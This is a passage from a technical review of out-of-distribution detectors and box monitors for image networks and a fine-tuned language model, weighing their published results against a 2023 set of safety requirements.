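Bensalem and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2023 position paper, accept this limitation. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain, so they aim to show with high confidence that the error rate is small. For box monitors, they propose calculating a separate error limit for each box from the known data points inside it. One tool they suggest is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one.

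By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 1.5 million points in each box to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the observed rate. These should be new points, since the network rarely gets its training data wrong. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the results for individual boxes into a guarantee for the whole system.

### When the argument has a missing premise

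A safety claim needs several pieces of evidence, and engineers may be more confident in some than in others. The 2023 paper suggests combining them with Dempster-Shafer theory, which works with degrees of belief and lets some belief remain uncommitted. But the combined figure means little if the evidence doesn't logically imply the claim. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) demonstrates this with a network that draws boxes around pedestrians.

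If a predicted box leaves out part of a pedestrian, the car may treat that space as free road. Cheng, Schuster and Burton therefore measure how much each predicted box would have to grow to cover the box that a human labeller drew. In their example, making every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high is enough for all the training images. They then argue as follows:

- The training data faithfully represents the conditions in which the car will drive.
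- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.
- Therefore, the enlarged boxes will always cover the pedestrians on the road.

When they translated the argument into formal logic, the conclusion didn't follow, because the argument also needs the premise that the labelled boxes contain the whole pedestrian. If a labelled box leaves out a pedestrian's arm, a predicted box could cover the labelled box and still miss the arm. After adding this premise and the rule that covering is transitive (if *A* covers *B* and *B* covers *C*, then *A* covers *C*), they could complete the proof with a theorem prover.

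If an engineer is 100% confident in both of the original premises and reports 100% confidence in the conclusion, that figure is only an upper bound. If the engineer were only 90% sure that the labels were right, the argument could support at most 90% confidence in the conclusion.

The completed proof still relies on a very strong version of the first premise, that whatever holds for every training image also holds for every image on the road. Cheng, Schuster and Burton chose it to keep the example simple. The 2023 programme would need similar premises, for example that last year's fleet data represents next year's driving and that the labels are correct, though some test collections for OoD detectors contain mislabelled images.

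### A detector that rejects everything

A detector that rejects every input satisfies both containments, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector would make the system safe but useless. The four requirements therefore need a fifth, for availability. It could require, for example, that the detector accept at least 95% of the inputs that lie inside the HSOD and about which the network is certain. Engineers could test this by sampling too.

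Unnecessary rejections can also be dangerous. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied a simulated car that brakes if its network detects an obstacle or its OoD detector rejects the image. They gave a missed obstacle a severity of 3, because it can cause a head-on collision, and unnecessary braking a severity of 1, because another car may hit the vehicle from behind. Risk is the sum of each failure's probability times its severity. A detector that rejects everything would have a risk of 0.9 if obstacles were present 10% of the time.

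Yuhas and Easwaran also accounted for computing time. The network and the detector shared one small processor and had to finish within 250 milliseconds, and a late answer gave no protection. A search over image sizes, detector types and thresholds reduced the risk from 0.6337 without a detector to 0.2104 with one. This cut the original risk by about two-thirds; the 42.3% reduction they report is the absolute difference.

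The best design left time for the detector by giving the network smaller images than it had used on its own. With a deadline of 200 milliseconds, no design was feasible on Yuhas and Easwaran's hardware. The figures depend on simulated driving with artificial rain, and on the assumption that results are independent between images, which they admit is unrealistic. But the study shows that a detector needs a time limit, which the 2023 requirements leave out.

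### Should the detector look for errors instead?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors. One reason is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. As they increasingly brightened a set of small photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs stopped being in-distribution. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications and proposes a definition based on how well models perform on an input.

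Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OoD detector, one that rejected all OoD images and accepted all others. They tested it on ordinary images combined with 27 sets of OoD images. Even when the OoD images showed unfamiliar classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because it accepted ordinary images that the network had misclassified. When the OoD images were altered versions of ordinary ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

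Whether missing 7% of errors is acceptable depends on how common errors are. If the network errs on 1% of all inputs, missed errors occur on 0.07% of all inputs, which would meet a limit of 0.1%.

Cheng and colleagues come close to the same position in the 2023 paper, where they remark that it may be enough to show that the network's error rate among accepted inputs is below ε. This is simpler than requirement 4 because engineers only have to count errors, without separately defining certainty. It would also expose the detector in the earlier example, which accepted all 500 errors. But an error count covers only the conditions in the sample. If the sample contains no snow, the error rate in snow remains unknown, so the system still needs something like requirement 1 to keep it within tested conditions.

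The results from Dario and colleagues show why the error rate among accepted inputs is worth reporting. Their runway network was wrong on 20.2% of test images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. They added a check on the aircraft's position and angle, a check on image properties such as brightness, and a box monitor. Together, these caught about half of the errors but also rejected correct predictions on 31.1% of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the remaining images, which made up 59.2% of the total. The box monitor alone lowered the error rate among accepted images to 18.1% while rejecting only about a tenth of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of such systems is still too low for safety-critical use.

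Current practice falls some way short of the 2023 requirements. In their survey, Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of its safety and equate "in-distribution" with "safe". They call for a standard that defines how to verify and validate detectors, including metrics that reflect the different consequences of missed OoD inputs and false alarms. Few of the papers they reviewed reported running times, and even fewer considered the worst case. When engineers find a part of the domain that the training data covers poorly, they usually refine the requirements or narrow the domain.

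## How well have the authors' later detectors worked on images and language models?

After 2022 the group moved from classifiers, which give each image one label, to object detectors, which draw a rectangle (a bounding box) around each object they find and label it. A street scene can contain both a familiar car and an unfamiliar camel, so the monitor has to accept or reject each object separately.

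### Boxes for every detected object

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) adds box monitors to Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, without retraining it. Faster R-CNN proposes 1,000 regions of an image that might contain an object and then classifies them. For each object, BAM uses the 1,024 neuron values of the penultimate layer as the feature vector. Like earlier box monitors, it fits multiple boxes to each class, and a common class such as "car" can have 7,000.

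BAM then enlarges the boxes until they accept 95% of in-distribution objects. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OoD objects that the monitor still accepts at this setting, so lower is better.

Wu and colleagues trained networks on KITTI and BDD100K, two collections of driving scenes, and took OoD objects from three collections of everyday photographs. They compared BAM with VOS, which retrains the object detector using artificial outliers. BAM had the lower FPR95 in 16 of 18 comparisons. With a standard network trained on KITTI, BAM accepted 1.6% to 5.2% of OoD objects, compared with 7.5% to 19.0% for VOS. Both methods did much worse with the same type of network trained on BDD100K, where BAM accepted 31% to 48% and VOS accepted 42% to 54%.

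On KITTI, the monitor raised the average running time from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. With 7,000 boxes for cars on BDD100K, the time per image rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, or about 11%. The 1.65% figure in the paper's introduction therefore understates the overhead of a large monitor.

These results bear mainly on requirement 4 of the 2023 position paper, under which the detector must reject every input about which the network is uncertain. Foreign objects count as such inputs because any label the network gives them is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues would not call a wrong prediction certain. But FPR95 does not count mistakes on familiar objects, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian. It also measures how many foreign objects get through when availability is fixed at 95%. A safety claim would require setting a limit on errors and then measuring availability.

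The group did not repeat its 2022 corner tests on BAM. The old method could not handle a layer of 1,024 neurons, because two bits per neuron make 2,048 variables, about ten times the practical limit of a binary decision diagram.

### Errors in the test data

OoD detectors performed much worse on YOLO, a family of single-stage object detectors, than on Faster R-CNN. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, a 2026 IEEE journal article extending a 2025 conference paper, Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the test data.

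Most researchers use a benchmark that came with VOS. Its OoD images are supposed to contain no objects from the training classes, so every object that the network finds and the monitor accepts counts as an error. If one of these images does contain such an object, for example a car, the benchmark counts an error even when the network identifies the car correctly and the monitor is right to accept it.

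Wu and colleagues searched the benchmark's 1,852 OpenImages photographs with an object detector that recognises more than 500 categories. They found 220 in-distribution objects in 104 images. These made up 12.75% of all objects reported by the network trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and 13.77% for the one trained on BDD100K. These errors in the benchmark had raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for the PASCAL-VOC network and 5.58 for the BDD100K network.

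A short calculation shows why the effect varies. Let *p* be the share of in-distribution objects among the supposed OoD objects, *a* the share of them that the monitor accepts, and *r* its true false positive rate. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-p)\,r + p\,a$$

and the error is $p(a - r)$. With *p* at 13% and *a* at 95%, a monitor with a true rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 21%, while one with a true rate of 50% appears to have 56%. The better monitor loses more.

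The opposite error also occurs, because some in-distribution images contain unlabelled foreign objects, such as penguins and camels. If the network mistakes a camel for a horse and the monitor rejects it, the benchmark counts a false alarm. Engineers then have to loosen the threshold to get back to 95% acceptance. Wu and colleagues estimated that 16.5% of BDD100K test images and almost 9% of PASCAL-VOC test images contain such objects. In PASCAL-VOC, they make up about 5.6% of the objects counted. If the network reported all of them, a perfect monitor's correct rejections would use up its whole 5% allowance for false alarms.

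Unusual in-distribution objects, such as birds with rare shapes, also push the threshold up. Removing them lowered BAM's FPR95 on one YOLO test from 53% to 45%. However, these objects still belong to classes the system has to recognise, just as a car has to recognise oddly dressed pedestrians. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without them, which is sensible because reporting only the results without them would hide a real difficulty.

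Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about the benchmark by inspecting its images. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, they found people and dining tables, both training classes, in the OoD sets. They also found that the network reported no objects in up to 59% of the images in one set. FPR95 counts only reported objects, so it does not penalize a network for overlooking a camel on the road. In image classification, ImageNet-1k is a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from its validation set that belong to none of those classes. Every combination of classifier and OoD detector they tested accepted at least 51% of these images at the usual setting.

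The old benchmark is still in use. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, cite both analyses of its errors and do not dispute them, but they still evaluate their monitor, PLUM, on the original images and count every detection in an OoD image as OoD. On BDD100K with OpenImages, PLUM had an FPR95 of 13.87%. If the 13.77% share of in-distribution objects also holds for their network, a perfect monitor that accepted 95% of those objects would have an FPR95 of about 13%, so the benchmark could show almost no further improvement.

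PLUM has a kind of guarantee that the 2023 paper lacks. It compares an object's Mahalanobis distance only with those of in-distribution objects of similar size, and treats objects that touch the image border separately. On BDD100K, the false-alarm rate across these groups ranged from 0% to 36.6% with one threshold for all objects, and from 2.6% to 5.8% with PLUM. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for each group, which holds if the reference objects are statistically interchangeable with new ones. This limit concerns availability and does not show that PLUM meets requirement 1 or 4.

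### Training the network to ignore foreign objects

Wu and colleagues next changed the object detector itself. Object detectors learn to separate objects from background, and they output only what they classify as objects. If the network classified foreign objects as background, fewer false detections would reach the monitor.

For this they needed "proximal" OoD images, which show things that resemble the training classes without belonging to them. A language model suggested categories, and the group took about 2,000 matching images from a collection called Caltech 256. An automatic filter discarded images in which another network found an in-distribution object. The group then trained the network for 20 more rounds on the original data and the proximal images together, using the classification loss

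$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda L_{\text{prox}}$$

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the network for detecting anything in a proximal image. The proximal images are real photographs, whereas the 2022 repair, which also retrained the network, used invented feature vectors that perhaps no image could produce.

For testing, the group built two new sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the training classes and one with very different objects or none. The proximal categories do not overlap with the test categories. The table shows the total number of false detections across both sets for YOLOv10, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a transformer-based object detector.

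| Object detector | Training data | Original | Monitor alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both | Reduction with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| YOLOv10 | PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
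| RT-DETR | PASCAL-VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

Fine-tuning alone removed more false detections than the monitor alone in every row, though the difference was very small for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC. For YOLO on BDD100K, fine-tuning lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a network finds and labels familiar objects, by about one percentage point.

The YOLO figures for the combination slightly overstate how well it works. They match the monitor's FPR95 after unusual in-distribution objects were removed. With those objects included, the published rates imply 150 false detections instead of 127 on BDD100K, and 264 instead of 194 on PASCAL-VOC. The reductions would then be 89% and 81%.

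The choice of proximal images had a fairly small effect. In a separate test on BDD100K, the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the training classes cut false detections by 85%, and the most distant ones cut them by 75%. The closest categories reduced accuracy on familiar objects slightly more. Some mistakes remained after both fine-tuning and monitoring. A white tiger cub was classified as a cat. A monkey on grass was classified as a bird, probably because the network associates greenery with birds.

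Engineers can also fine-tune a network to reduce a known type of error. A network trained on BDD100K falsely detected more than 1,000 pedestrians in photographs of horses. After fine-tuning with 100 other horse images, it falsely detected about 300.

Whether this makes a car safer depends on what the car does next. A car that mistakes a horse for a pedestrian will probably brake. If the network has learned to treat the horse as background, the car may drive on unless another sensor detects the animal. Under Requirement 2, "uncertain" is a correct output, but a network that ignores the horse doesn't give that warning. It still scores well because the test counts only false detections. A fuller test would also record how the car responds to foreign objects in its path.

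The study reduces one source of the errors that requirements 3 and 4 are meant to control, but it does not directly test any of the four requirements. Its count over 2,000 selected photographs does not measure the error rate in operation. Its corrected test data help support a more basic assumption, that the labels behind a safety claim are correct.

### Graded scores and several layers

Wu and colleagues used k-nearest neighbours (KNN) as the monitor in these experiments, rather than a box monitor. KNN measures how far a new feature vector lies from the closest stored training vectors. It did better than BAM in most of their tests. KNN has to keep a large set of training vectors, so the more compact box monitors would still be attractive if they could match its accuracy.

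Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) closed much of this gap for image classifiers in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their monitor, BBAS, replaces the yes-or-no output with a graded score. One version counts how many values lie outside the limits of the best-fitting box, and another adds up how far outside they lie. An engineer can choose a threshold without redrawing the boxes.

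BBAS also monitors earlier layers, which contain too many values to fit boxes to directly. For each channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image), it records the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions where the channel is active. It forms clusters from the activity shares alone, then fits boxes to all the measurements. The strongest version computes a score for every class and weights each score by the network's probability for that class.

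Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for classifiers. The table shows FPR95 for the weighted version of BBAS that counts exceeded limits. Images are "far" if they differ strongly from the training data and "near" if they resemble it.

| Training data | Far: KNN | Far: BBAS | Near: KNN | Near: BBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.3% | 20.1% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
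| CIFAR-100 | 53.7% | 42.2% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 27.3% | 22.5% | 60.2% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 34.1% | 22.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% |

BBAS clearly improves on KNN for far images but only slightly for near images, and it still accepts two-thirds of the near images on ImageNet-1K. Using more layers doesn't always help. On CIFAR-100, adding the last three convolutional layers raised the probability that an OoD image scores as more anomalous than an ordinary one from 83.5% to 90.0% for far images, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.1% for near images.

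The graded score does not solve the problem of unsupported corners, because every point inside a box scores zero, whether it lies among the training vectors or in an empty corner. Like BAM, BBAS provides evidence about requirement 4 only for foreign images, and its tests do not establish an upper bound on the system's error rate.

### Boxes for a language model

Language models raise a similar problem when developers fine-tune them for one subject, because users can still ask about anything. *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses boxes to reject questions outside the subject. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the model's original weights and trains small extra matrices. The first matrix compresses an internal vector to 32 values, which LoRA-BAM uses as the feature vector. LoRA-BAM then fits boxes to clusters of training questions and widens each side in proportion to the standard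 deviation within the cluster.

A tight box may reject a familiar question that is worded differently. The group therefore had another language model paraphrase the training questions and added a loss equal to the distance between the feature vectors of a question and its paraphrase. Fine-tuning then pulls the two vectors together, so the boxes need less widening.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical exam questions and tested it on 100 questions from each of five other subjects. They set the thresholds to accept 95% of in-distribution questions. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published percentages as if each method had been tested on a separate sample of 100 questions.

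| Subject | Rejected by LoRA-BAM | Rejected by Mahalanobis distance | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 55% | 25% | 30 (17 to 43) |
| Biology | 58% | 49% | 9 (−5 to 23) |
| Nutrition | 91% | 35% | 56 (45 to 67) |
| Law | 95% | 96% | −1 (−7 to 5) |
| Computer science | 84% | 77% | 7 (−4 to 18) |

The sample supports the advantage on anatomy and nutrition, but not on biology or computer science. Both methods answered the same questions, so comparing their results question by question might show whether the smaller differences are real. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs, and the group used only a few random seeds. LoRA-BAM rejected 3% of paraphrased medical questions, compared with 7% for Mahalanobis distance.

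Without the paraphrase loss, the boxes had no clear advantage over Mahalanobis distance. At their loosest published setting, they rejected 9% of paraphrased medical questions, 22% of anatomy questions and 54% of computer science questions, compared with 6%, 24% and 97% for Mahalanobis distance. Adding the paraphrase loss lowered Mahalanobis distance's computer science result from 97% to 77%, so the table compares the two methods on a model trained to suit the boxes. If each method used the model that suits it better, LoRA-BAM would still do better on anatomy and nutrition but worse on computer science.

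The experiment comes closest to testing requirement 1, that the detector accept only inputs inside the human-specified operational domain. That domain would have to be medicine without anatomy or nutrition, an odd boundary for a medical assistant. Rejecting an anatomy question counts as a success even if the model would have answered it correctly. To test requirement 4, the group would have to check the model's answers and show that LoRA-BAM rejects the questions the model gets wrong.
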